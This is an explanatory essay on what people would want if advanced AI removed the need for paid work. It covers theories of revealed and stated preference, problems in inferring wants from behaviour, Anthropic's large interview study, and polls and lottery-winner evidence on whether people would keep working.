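# What people would want in a world transformed by advanced AI, and how to find out

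## What does it mean to ask what people would want?

The conditions people live in shape what they want. Almost everyone alive today has had to earn a living or rely on somebody who did, and has competed with others for jobs, houses and places at good schools. Advanced AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people now do for pay, at lower cost, could remove many of those pressures. Some present wants might then disappear, others might persist, and new ones might form. It is difficult to predict which, because nobody has lived in such a world and anyone who speculates about it has been shaped by present conditions.

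A well-known attempt is *Deep Utopia* (2024), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His earlier book *Superintelligence* dealt with what might happen if AI development went wrong, and *Deep Utopia* supposes that it goes well. Hammerton (2024) notes in a review that shallower conceptions of utopia already do away with scarcity and work. Bostrom goes further and imagines a "post-instrumental" society, in which human effort serves no practical purpose. The question of what people would want arises even under somewhat milder assumptions.

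### The assumed conditions

Four changes are enough to raise it, and they do different things to a want.

One assumption is material abundance. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* describes a scenario from Bostrom's book in which AI does all economically valuable work at near-zero cost. Even then, someone without a wage would need another claim on what the machines make, such as a public income or a share in the companies. The assumption has to include that everyone has such a claim, since we already know that people with no money would want money. Some goods cannot become abundant. The value of a positional good to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have, and the number of top places is limited. The blogger Daniel S. Smith, writing about Bostrom's book, gives the example of Oxford and Harvard, which can only take so many people however rich the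 world becomes.

Another condition is that the economy no longer needs human labour. People may still work if they like, but neither incomes nor production depend on it. Economists dispute this. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk to staff at Google DeepMind, Tyler Cowen (2026) expects leisure to grow but rejects predictions of mass unemployment. He thinks many jobs will still require humans, and that some work has value because a human did it, such as Taylor Swift singing a love song as a woman in love, which an AI can't do even if it can write the song. If Cowen is right, the condition will hold only in part. It is still a useful simplification because it separates wanting to work from needing to.

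The third change is expert advice for everyone, on medicine, law, money or how to live. People disagree about whether this advice will lead to better decisions. In the April and May 2026 survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 58.3% of experts expected AI to make people in the United States better at difficult decisions over the next twenty years, compared with 36.9% of the public. Slightly more of the public (39%) expected people to get worse at them.

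The last condition is the power to alter one's own mind and desires. Bostrom writes of human nature becoming "fully malleable". Abundance, free time and advice change what a person can get, whereas this power changes what the person wants, so a want can end without being satisfied. It may also arrive much later than the others, if at all. The Independent, in its account of Bostrom's deep future, puts it years or millennia away. So it makes sense to ask first what people would want with the other three conditions in place and their minds much as they are now, and then to ask again with this one added.

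Forecasters disagree by decades about the timing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect AI that a company would prefer to the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. That is a narrower milestone than the automation of all work. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives an 80% chance that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and, if that happens, expects it in 2050. The dates also depend on how the question is worded. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but of every occupation being automated only by 2098.

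### Prediction, welfare and guidance

"What would people want?" can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse. A smoker will almost certainly want a cigarette next year, but it wouldn't be good for her. Many people think the law should let her buy it anyway, because the choice belongs to her. Someone can hold all three views without contradiction, because the first is a prediction, the second is a judgement about welfare, and the third is a judgement about whose wishes should guide a decision.

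What people will come to want in a world with advanced AI is likewise a matter of prediction, and evidence can bear on it. *a solved world*, an Arena Magazine essay on Bostrom's book, boldly predicts that any humans who lived to see such a world would change, and would want to change, so that a future in which people keep the desires they brought from the African savanna is a fantasy. That may be right, but predictions in this area have a mixed record. In the 1930s the economist John Maynard Keynes expected his readers' grandchildren to work fifteen hours a week, and Cowen notes that few people do.

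Even if the essay's prediction is correct, it doesn't follow that the change would be good for anyone. A company that sold mood implants might design them so that customers came to want little except the next model. The prediction that customers will want the next model would then be true, but it would be no evidence that the next model was good for them. A prediction of wants wouldn't settle the matter even if, as some philosophers hold, a good life consists in getting what one wants. A person whose desires change has two sets of them, and the prediction doesn't establish whether her life goes better when she gets what she wanted before or what she wants afterwards.

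Knowing what would be good for people wouldn't settle what to do now, either. Even if there were conclusive proof that people would be happier and better company without ambition, a government that removed ambition from its citizens would, on most views, wrong them, because they hadn't agreed to it. Guesses about what people will enjoy in twenty years can also be mistaken, and a mistake does far more harm if it shapes something nobody can undo than if it shapes a museum. In the meantime, the people making the decisions and everyone the decisions affect still have present needs to meet, such as paying rent.

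The same applies in the other direction. A government may have excellent reasons to protect jobs this year because its citizens want and need them, but we can't infer from this whether those citizens' grandchildren will want jobs. The citizens may also want their grandchildren to work. A decision made now might well take that into account, but it is a present want about a later world, not a forecast of what the grandchildren will want.

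### Instrumental and intrinsic wants

For any of these questions, it helps to know what a given want is for. People want some things as a means to something else (instrumental wants) and others for their own sake (intrinsic wants). A rough test is to ask whether a person would still want the means if she already had the end, for certain, by some other route. Smith points out that Bill Gates still has to exercise to stay fit, but that in Bostrom's utopia a pill or some nanobots would do the job better. Someone who runs only to stay fit would then stop, while someone who loves running would carry on. Most runners presumably run for both reasons and couldn't say how much each matters.

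Bostrom calls the general problem deep redundancy, according to *New Book Summary*, a digest of *Deep Utopia*. Shallow redundancy is the loss of jobs. Deep redundancy also affects leisure, because shopping, exercise and learning have instrumental value, and it is unclear how much of their appeal would remain without it.

A promotion is a good test of what happens to a want under the four conditions. Ruth, an engineer at a city waterworks, wants to become head of her department. She wants the money and the respect, and she thinks the work would be more interesting. Mixed motives like hers seem to be common. Dünya's *Yapay zekâ daha çok işi yok edecek mi?* reports on a poll of 1,158 American adults that Elon University published in October 2026. In it, 81% of workers called having a paid job very important to their role in the family, and 70% called it very important to the meaning and purpose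 of their lives.

Much of Ruth's desire for more money disappears. She wants a higher salary to pay off the mortgage, look after her father and retire in comfort, and if she has all of this anyway, she doesn't need the rise to get it. But suppose she also wanted the money to outbid other families for a house on the one street that overlooks the river. She would still have that reason to want more, because the house is a positional good and the other families have grown richer too.

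Ruth would probably still want respect, since nothing in the four conditions supplies it or makes it pointless, but the promotion might no longer bring it. People respect the head of a waterworks partly because they depend on her for their water. If an AI ran the works better than she could, the title might become mostly ceremonial, though that would be enough for some people. Ruth could look for respect elsewhere, such as in a choir or on a sailing club's committee. That could work if she wanted the good opinion of people she admires, since every member of a choir can have that at once. But if she wanted to rank above her colleagues, someone in the choir would have to rank below her. This is why *New Book Summary* lists status among the things that would stay limited at any level of technology.

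The interest of the job looks like the easiest part to replace. Hard problems about pumps and pressure can still be absorbing when an AI can solve them, just as a crossword is absorbing even though its setter knows the answers. But Ruth may be absorbed because a hundred thousand people go without water if she gets it wrong, and no puzzle replaces that. She wants people to need her, and they won't if an AI runs the works. Bostrom's partial remedy, which the Arena Magazine essay mentions, is that a friend can give you a purpose by requiring that you personally do something for them. That seems reasonable, but far less depends on a favour for a friend than on a city's water supply.

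So the promotion could become irrelevant to Ruth while several of her reasons for wanting it remained. The distinction is useful mainly because, even when a person is right that she wants a promotion, we can't infer from that what she would want once promotions no longer served a purpose.

It is harder to say what people would want if technology can alter their minds. The Independent's account of Bostrom's deep future includes brain implants that can simulate feelings such as pleasure or satisfaction. An implant that made Ruth feel respected would not give her what she wanted, because she wanted people to think well of her, and the implant wouldn't change what they think. She could instead have her desire for respect removed, which would leave nothing unsatisfied. But Ruth as she is today may strongly object to becoming someone who doesn't care what anybody thinks of her, and the later Ruth's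 contentment doesn't obviously answer that objection.

Ruth herself can be wrong about which of her motives matters most to her. Her stated preference is what she says she wants when asked. Her revealed preference is the ranking of options that an observer infers from what she chooses when other options are available. If she turned down a better-paid post at a private firm last year, money may not be her main motive. Her idealised preference is what she would want under improved conditions, such as full information and clear reasoning. For example, the head of department might spend most of the week on budgets, and if Ruth knew this, she might prefer to stay in her current job.

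An adaptive preference is one shaped by the options a person has, as when people stop wanting what they cannot get. If Ruth had lost the post to someone else three times and now said, sincerely, that she had never much cared for it, her preference might be adaptive. Much of the present attachment to paid work might be adaptive too. People who cannot live without a job have a strong reason to learn to like having one. If they no longer needed a job, some of that liking might disappear, while some might remain because it never depended on the need.

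### Four senses of "deeper"

Talk of what people want "deep down" suggests that wants come in layers and that a change of conditions would remove the upper ones. But "deeper" has several meanings. One want can be deeper than another because it explains why the person has the other: Ruth wants the salary for the sake of a pension and the pension for the sake of security, so security is the deeper want. A want can also be deeper because it is more stable and lasts through changes of mood, age and circumstance. It can be deeper because it is better informed, so that learning more wouldn't change it. Or it can be deeper because the person endorses it, meaning she is glad to have it and would keep it if she could choose her wants. (One way to work out what one endorses is to aim for reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting particular judgements and general principles until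 they support one another.) Endorsement is mostly a private matter at present, since people can't do much about the wants they disown, but it would become a practical matter if they could alter their desires.

A want can be basic, stable, well informed or endorsed by the person who has it, and wants often have some of these qualities without the others. A craving for salted peanuts is very basic but passes in ten minutes. A lung specialist who smokes has a stable, well-informed want that she wishes she didn't have. A recent convert to a cause may fully endorse his new wants even though they rest on a factual mistake.

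Or suppose Ruth wants the promotion ultimately because she wants to outdo her brother. She wants to outdo him for its own sake, has wanted to since she was nine, and is under no illusion about it. She is also ashamed of this want and would take a pill to be rid of it. It is probably her deepest want if "deeper" means more basic, more stable or better informed, and abundance won't remove it, but it hardly counts as deep if "deeper" means endorsed. An AI adviser told to serve Ruth's deeper wants would have to help her beat her brother or help her stop caring, depending on which sense its designers meant.

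## What do present choices and answers reveal?

To serve Ruth's deeper wants, however "deeper" is defined, an adviser would first have to know what she wants now. It could watch what she chooses, or it could ask her. Economists have mostly preferred to watch, because people usually have to give something up to choose a thing but not to say they want it.

### Inferring wants from choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behaviour that relied only on what people buy, not on satisfactions that nobody can observe. Economists now call its main condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she has revealed that she prefers the first. The axiom requires that she never buy the second basket when she could afford the first.

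Suppose that tea costs £1 a packet and cakes cost £2 each, and a man spends £10 on two packets and four cakes. He could have had four packets and two cakes for £8. The following week tea costs £2 and cakes cost £1. Now he spends his £10 on four packets and two cakes, although his first basket would have cost him only £8. He has broken the axiom. As long as he would always like a bit more of something, no fixed ranking of baskets explains both purchases. (His tastes may have changed, of course, or he may have had guests.)

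The weak axiom compares only two baskets at a time, so it can miss a cycle in which someone takes A over B, B over C and C over A. The generalised axiom covers chains of any length. If a shopper bought each basket in a chain from A to Z when she could have afforded the next, the axiom requires that she never bought Z when A would have cost her less. Economists care about this condition because of a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967 and Hal Varian put into its present form in 1982. A utility function gives a higher number to whatever a person prefers. If a finite record of purchases meets the condition, some utility function exists on which every purchase was the best the shopper could afford. If the record breaks the condition, only trivial functions fit, such as one that rates everything the same.

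An observer with only a woman's receipts can test whether her purchases fit one stable ranking of preferences, recover part of that ranking, and narrow down what she would buy at prices she hasn't faced. The ranking shows the order of her preferences, but not their strength or the reasons for them. For example, a chain smoker who buys forty cigarettes a day at every price can pass the test perfectly.

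*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) distinguishes two views of why anyone should respect such a ranking. On one view, a person's choices are evidence of her true objectives, and the objectives are what matter. On the other, her choices deserve respect simply because she made them, and we need not suppose that anything lies behind them. Bernheim and Rangel take the second view, which Bernheim traces to the origins of revealed preference. This view avoids a lot of psychology, but it is of limited use for predicting what Ruth would want in a different world, because that requires knowing why she chose what she did.

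### Sen's objections

Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) challenged the link between choice and welfare by distinguishing sympathy from commitment. If knowing that other people are being tortured makes you feel sick, and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy, and you benefit yourself as well as them. If the knowledge doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act from commitment. A person acting from commitment may choose an option that she expects to leave her worse off than another would, so an observer would be wrong to take her choice as a sign of what was best for her.

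The two motives can produce the same behaviour today and different behaviour later. Two nurses might both turn down a better post abroad, one because she loves her ward, and the other because the ward is short of staff and she thinks she ought to stay, though she would love to go. If machines could staff the ward, the first nurse might still want to be there, but the second might leave. Much present work probably involves this second kind of commitment, to patients, pupils, customers or dependants, and that reason for working would disappear if those people no longer needed the help.

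Choices can also fail to track welfare for less noble reasons. They may reflect a person's values, but they may equally reflect impulse, addiction, social pressure or a passing fad. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, give the example of someone who puts career before relationships, a choice that looks the same to an observer whether it comes from ambition or pressure. They are equally worried about companies that design products, including AI systems, to exploit the gap between what people choose and what they value. The revealed preference account would treat three hours of scrolling through a feed as evidence that the person wanted to scroll, even if the feed was designed to keep her scrolling.

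Economists have tried to repair the account by discounting choices that people make under bad conditions, or by correcting preferences for bias and missing information. But these repairs require deciding which conditions are bad and how much information is enough, and Edelman and colleagues argue that nothing in a preference ordering can settle this. They add that an observer can't compare every possible pair of options, so she needs some idea of what people value even to decide which questions to ask. To find out whether someone cares about integrity, for instance, she would have to know to ask about keeping promises under pressure. Their alternative, thick models of value, would represent people's reasons along with their rankings, but they concede that it is still mostly theoretical.

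Despite both objections, revealed preference remains useful for predicting what people will do next week in roughly the same circumstances, for example that the smoker will buy cigarettes. The objections become serious when someone uses the same data to measure welfare or to predict behaviour after circumstances have changed.

### When choices conflict

Real people also contradict themselves. A man decides on Monday to go to the gym on Friday, then on Friday decides to stay at home. Bernheim and Rangel still try to use choice as the guide. They describe each decision by its set of options and its "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't matter to somebody deciding on the person's behalf, such as the order of dishes on a menu or which option is the default. By their definition, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never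 chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, their criterion doesn't rank them.

This relation can't be circular, however erratic the choices, because Bernheim and Rangel assume that a person picks something from every finite set of options. If the relation put a over b, b over c and c over a, she couldn't choose any of the three when offered them all, since a would rule out b, b would rule out c, and c would rule out a. They also prove that no other criterion makes more comparisons without at some point overruling a choice the person made.

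Bernheim and Rangel's approach leaves many comparisons unresolved. In an example loosely based on an experiment with jam, a shopper chooses strawberry over any other single flavour, but gives up and takes nothing when offered thirty. He may have rejected strawberry, or he may have been overwhelmed, so Bernheim and Rangel accept that either strawberry or nothing could be best for him. They treat the man and the gym the same way. Some people would trust his decision on Monday because he made it at a calm distance, while others would trust Friday's because only then did he feel what exercise was like, and we can't tell from his choices alone which to trust. An analyst may discard choices that someone made while confused or manipulated, but Bernheim and Rangel want the analyst to say so openly and give objective grounds.

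In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to that last step, and to a large body of behavioural economics that does something similar more boldly. In what they call preference purification, the analyst treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited brainpower and perfect self-control. This assumes that each of us contains a rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and they see no reason to believe that such an agent exists.

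Infante and colleagues imagine a cafeteria where Joe takes the cream cake or the fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact in his memory. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. This knowledge may not settle how to weigh health against pleasure, and so which is better, and he still feels drawn to whichever is in front. Infante and colleagues think he would break no principle of sound reasoning by taking it. If so, removing all of Joe's errors wouldn't produce a stable preference. Even if a truly rational being must have a preference between any two things, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and it would be odd to claim that Joe had it all along.

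This seems right, but it rules out less than it may appear to. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity because the tariffs are complicated. Their argument also doesn't refute Bernheim and Rangel's basic criterion, although they call it rather unhelpful, because a criterion that leaves gaps doesn't need an inner agent to fill them. *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2023) argues that even purification doesn't need an inner agent, if rationality means having consistent preferences and not following a particular process of reasoning. But there may be several ways to make inconsistent preferences consistent, and consistency alone doesn't favour any of them. So an AI adviser that looked for Ruth's true preference between a working life and a life of leisure might find that she favours whichever one it describes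 first.

### What perfect data can leave open

Even if a person never contradicted herself, never made a mistake, and let an economist watch every decision she made about work, the economist might still be unable to tell what she would want if she no longer needed a wage.

Take two people, Ada and Ben. Each has 100 waking hours a week and works h of them at an hourly wage w. Neither has any other income, so each can consume c = wh. Ada cares about consumption and free time, and her utility is

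ln c + 1.5 ln(100 − h).

(The logarithm, ln, means that each extra pound or hour matters less than the one before.) Ben likes working for its own sake as well, but he also cares more about free time. His utility is

ln c + ln h + 3 ln(100 − h).

With c = wh, Ada's utility is ln w + ln h + 1.5 ln(100 − h). The wage appears only in the separate term ln w, so it doesn't affect the best h. At the best h, the utility gained from a little more work equals the utility lost from having less free time, so 1/h = 1.5/(100 − h), which gives h = 40. Ben's utility is ln w + 2 ln h + 3 ln(100 − h). The same step gives 2/h = 3/(100 − h), so h is also 40.

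Both of them therefore work 40 hours at every wage, so an economist couldn't tell them apart by changing the wage. Their records also both satisfy the generalised axiom. Apart from the wage term, Ben's utility is exactly twice Ada's, so at any given wage they would rank all possible working weeks, including those they didn't choose, in the same order.

Then their incomes become fixed whether or not they work, so consumption no longer affects their choice. Ada is left with 1.5 ln(100 − h), which is largest when h is zero, so she stops working. Ben is left with ln h + 3 ln(100 − h), which is largest when 1/h = 3/(100 − h), so he still works 25 hours a week for no pay.

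An economist would probably guess that both Ada and Ben would stop working, because standard models of labour supply assume that people prefer leisure to work. The guess would be correct for Ada but not for Ben. That assumption may well be true of most people, but it isn't based on observing Ada and Ben.

The economist could tell them apart by looking at other kinds of choice. If an employer offered a job with exactly 20 hours a week, Ada would leave her 40-hour week for it if it paid about 30% more per hour. Ben would need about 69% more, because he would miss the work as well as the money. With enough offers like this, the economist could work out how each of them trades money against hours. She would still have to assume that they don't care where the money comes from, and some people do feel differently about money they earned. People whose incomes no longer depend on work, such as lottery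 winners, provide more direct evidence.

The economist had the advantage of knowing that Ada and Ben were rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that knowledge. Their interest is in AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. They describe a person using a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation and represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and bad habits. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

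What a person wants can't be inferred from her behaviour alone, even by an observer who can predict her every action. Any reward function is consistent with the observed behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner (a way of turning wants into actions), because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever she wants. An AI acting on her behalf can't avoid the risk this creates. Whatever it does, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the maximum possible shortfall.

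Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists do, would not rule out silly accounts of what a person wants, because those accounts are among the simplest. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose Ruth goes to work every morning. She might be perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what she does, she might want nothing and do it anyway, or she might want the opposite and pick the worst option every time. All three explanations fit her behaviour, and each takes hardly more code than a description of the behaviour alone. A realistic account, in which she wants money and respect but puts things off and worries too much about small risks, takes more code. Reversing every want in that account, and every method of pursuing it, produces another account of about the same length that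 also fits what she does.

The result about simplicity is less conclusive than the first one because it depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no settled definition. It also shouldn't make people doubt that they know some of what their friends want. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that humans share assumptions about wants and reasoning that go beyond the behaviour they observe. For example, nobody seriously thinks that Ruth is trying to make herself miserable. But these assumptions are weakest in the cases that matter here. A man's own family may disagree about whether he works seventy hours a week because he loves it or because he can't stop.

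### Asking people

The economist could also have asked Ada and Ben whether they would keep working if they had a guaranteed income. Ada would have said no and Ben yes. Asking would have been much easier than inventing job offers, but it would have worked only if they answered honestly and knew what they would do.

People answer differently when nothing depends on their answers. James Murphy and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, gathered 28 studies that measured both what people said they would pay for something and what they did pay. In the median comparison, the hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one, and in a few comparisons it was many times larger. A researcher could correct for an error of a third, but nobody can yet compare what people say about a world without paid work with what they do in one, so there is nothing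 to base a correction on.

The wording of a question matters as well. Infante and colleagues recount an experiment in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave some students a coffee mug and asked how much they would sell it back for. They asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, yet the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. It is hard to say which valuation is mistaken. Wording could easily affect answers about work in the same way. "Would you give up your job for a guaranteed income?" makes the job something to lose, while "If you had a guaranteed income, would you take a job?" makes it something to gain. A poll that asked only one of these questions might be measuring the effect of its wording.

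People also have trouble predicting their own feelings. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. Among those due to get it late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry, 78% chose something unhealthy if they chose while hungry, compared with 56% if they chose just after lunch. Among those due to get it just after lunch, the figures were 42% and 26%. People chose as if their hunger that day would predict their hunger a week later, which it doesn't. If they make this mistake about a feeling as familiar as hunger, they will probably find it harder to set aside the tiredness of a working life when they imagine never having to work again. Someone who says on a Friday evening that they would like to stop working for good might only need a month's rest.

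Surveys about happiness have a related problem. When people judge how satisfied they are with life as a whole, they give too much weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time, which psychologists call the focusing illusion. A questionnaire about AI and jobs makes people think about jobs, so they may overstate how much jobs matter to them. Their answers are still useful, but this is a reason to distrust a poll that asks only how important work is.

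### Asking again

An interviewer can ask people why they want what they first say they want, which a poll usually can't. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview during one week of December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude conducted the interviews. It asked everyone the same main questions, including what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers.

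Many people began with productivity. When the interviewer asked what they hoped it would make possible, many of them named something outside work. A person who had asked for help automating emails wanted more time with family. An office worker in Colombia said that AI had made them more efficient, and that last Tuesday this had meant cooking with their mother instead of finishing tasks. A freelancer in Japan hoped to spend less brainpower on clients' problems and read more books. Like Ruth's promotion, productivity was an instrumental want, and these later answers were closer to what people wanted it for.

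Not everybody moved away from work. The largest group, 18.8%, wanted what Anthropic calls professional excellence, with AI doing the routine tasks so that they could do the harder and more interesting ones. Another 11.1% mainly wanted free time for family, friends, hobbies or rest, and 9.7% wanted financial independence. Reasons can also change over time. A former butcher in Chile who started a business with AI's help said he first did it for the money but was now driven by seeing it help people. Asking about his motives only at the start, or only now, would have revealed just one of them.

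The second answer isn't necessarily the deeper one. Asking what productivity would make possible suggests that it must be for something, so a person who just likes doing a job well may feel obliged to give a further reason. People may also mention time with family because it is a respectable thing to want. Even that answer may not be the last. Cooking with your mother on a Tuesday is a treat when you would normally be at work, but the Colombian office worker might not want to do it every day if every day were free. An interviewer could ask about that, though the answer would be another forecast of feelings.

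Some regional differences suggest how far these wants depend on what people lack. The wish to start a business was most common in places such as Africa, South Asia and Latin America, where some people described AI as a way to get round a lack of funding. Help with managing a busy life was more popular in North America and Oceania. In East Asia, 15% wanted financial independence, the highest share of any region, and they often linked it to family obligations such as paying for their parents' retirement. If those parents had a secure income anyway, that reason for wanting money would disappear, as it would for Ruth and her father.

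These comparisons are suggestive at best because of who took part. Anthropic points out that its interviewees were active users who had already found Claude worth using. They had also chosen to be interviewed about it. About 23,000 came from North America and about 2,000 from sub-Saharan Africa, and people who use Claude in Lagos may differ more from their neighbours than users in Boston do from theirs. People who avoid AI, or can't get online, are missing. The interviews are therefore good evidence that certain wants exist and of how people connect them, but the percentages can't be taken as estimates for humanity, or even for everyone who uses AI. The magic-wand question limits the answers further because it asks what AI would do, so someone who most wants her brother's approval is unlikely to mention it.

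No team could read 80,508 interviews closely, so Claude also sorted the answers, which introduces errors. In an earlier study of conversations with Claude, Anthropic found that human raters and Claude agreed on between 84.3% and 93.9% of labels. If agreement was similar here, the difference between the 13.7% who wanted personal transformation and the 13.5% who wanted help managing their lives is too small to mean anything. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a second analysis of the same interviews, adds that Claude had to guess things such as people's occupations from passing remarks, and that the measures rest on what people happened to mention. Someone who never brought up status may still care about it. Researchers who specialise in interviews, writing for Social Science Space (2026), also question whether an AI with no lived experience can connect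 with people well enough to understand what their experiences mean to them.

The most serious limit for the question of which wants would survive may be that Claude recorded only one main want for each person, though it could record several worries and found 2.3 on average. Ruth wants the money, the respect and the interesting problems, but the table would have shown only one of them.

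## Would people want a life without paid work?

Most Americans say they wouldn't. In November 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research surveyed a representative sample of just over 2,000 adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world* that 65% rejected a world without work, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure. She points out that people were rejecting a future in which everything goes to plan, not a catastrophe.

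The people who rejected a world without work may not all have been rejecting the same thing. In the same poll, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Someone who would push that button presumably dislikes most of what AI would bring, so their answer about work may partly reflect their view of AI. The phrase "a world without work" is also vague, and will make some people think of a long holiday and others of their home town after the factory closed.

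In an earlier poll, Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that few of them liked the prospect of being free to pursue their interests. Young people and non-voters were the keenest, but fewer than 30% of either group liked it.

Many people don't expect the abundance that would make a life without paid work attractive. In the Elon University poll published as the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), 64% of workers called paid work extremely or very important to their identity, and 65% of all adults agreed that people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful. But 68% expected most jobs to pay too little for a decent lifestyle, and 62% expected most available jobs to be dull. People who dread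 that future could still be happy to stop working if they could live well without it.

### A guaranteed job or a guaranteed income

Some pollsters have asked people to choose between a guaranteed job and a guaranteed income. Time (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people in 60 countries, in which 52% preferred a world with guaranteed jobs, 39% preferred guaranteed incomes and 9% had no preference. At about 17 people per country, the sample is too small to show much about any one country. *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (Teslo, 2026) cites another Blue Rose poll, in which Americans chose good-paying jobs over direct income support by a wide margin. Teslo takes this as a sign that people who fear losing their jobs fear losing a whole social role, not only the pay.

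That may be true, but people might also choose the job because they don't believe they would get the income. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, told Time that people are more confident that they can get ahead through work than that the AI economy will give them a good and stable income. Americans have little confidence in their government to handle AI's effects on jobs. According to Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), 79% worry that it has no plan for the displacement of whole industries. Only 11% of workers in the Elon poll were highly confident that government agencies would be helpful if AI significantly affected their jobs.

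People may also judge a guaranteed income by the benefits they already know. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) explains that many existing benefits come with conditions and surveillance, whereas a basic income and a job guarantee are both meant for everyone. Someone who expects a guaranteed income to work like existing benefits could easily prefer the job. More people might choose the income if a pollster could convince them that it would arrive every month for life, without conditions or surveillance.

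Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, made the choice more concrete by asking workers about their own jobs and salaries. He surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. (Jacobs works partly at Google DeepMind, which builds AI and supported the survey.) He sorted workers by what they mainly valued in their jobs. A third valued the work for its own sake, for instance because it gave them a sense of purpose or taught them things. Another 26% mainly valued the pay and benefits, 23% the company of other people, and 17% recognition and prestige.

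Jacobs also asked how large a guaranteed income they would need to leave, in steps of 10% of salary. Most would leave if guaranteed their full salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it. Low and high earners gave similar answers, with 21% and 22% refusing 120%. The share who refused was slightly lower in blue-collar jobs (17%) than in white-collar ones (21%).

Three quarters of workers mainly value something other than the pay, yet most would leave if they kept the pay. Those who valued the work for its own sake didn't need much more money to leave than those who were there for the pay. The median was 80% of salary for the first group and 70% for the second. After Jacobs controlled for factors such as income and occupation, the average gap was about two percentage points, or five to six when he accounted for workers who refused every offer.

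This is probably because people can value a job for its purpose or companionship and still find a full working week a lot to give in return. They may also expect to find purpose and companionship elsewhere. Workers with non-monetary motives were more likely than others to say they would take up volunteering or something similar if they had the income but could no longer do their job.

Jacobs's results and the Blue Rose poll are easier to reconcile than they look, because a person can consistently want to leave her own job and want jobs to go on existing. If she leaves on full pay, she still lives among people who work, and she can probably go back if she gets bored. In a world without work, nobody around her would work either, and she would have no job to go back to.

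### People who could afford to stop

Lottery winners have had something like Jacobs's offer, and few have taken it. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), by Chan, Bales and two colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, reviews studies of several groups who don't work or don't need to. In the studies it discusses of American and Swedish lottery winners, 85% to 89% kept working.

Some of the prizes were too small to show much. The average in the Swedish study was just under $400,000 in 2026 dollars, which is only about $20,000 a year for twenty years. Most people with that much money still need a job. But the average in one of the American studies was $7.2 million, and the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. If 85% to 89% of winners kept working, those who stopped must have won roughly $20 million on average. A few enormous prizes could account for that, but perhaps many people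 would stop working for enough money, and the amount is higher than they would have guessed.

Winners tend to use the money to make work more flexible. Many of the Swedish winners took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time, and others reduced their hours. According to another study in the review, winners use about 11% of the money over their lifetimes to buy free time. Winners were most likely to keep working if they saw work as central to who they were or already had rewarding jobs. Older winners were more likely to retire.

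Trials of cash payments have had similarly modest effects, though the sums were much smaller. In the best-known American trial, run by the non-profit OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reports that recipients worked one to two hours less a week than the comparison group and had more leisure. But few people can live on $12,000 a year, and the recipients knew that the payments would end, so giving up a job would have been risky for most of them. The trial therefore can't show what people would do if they never needed a wage again.

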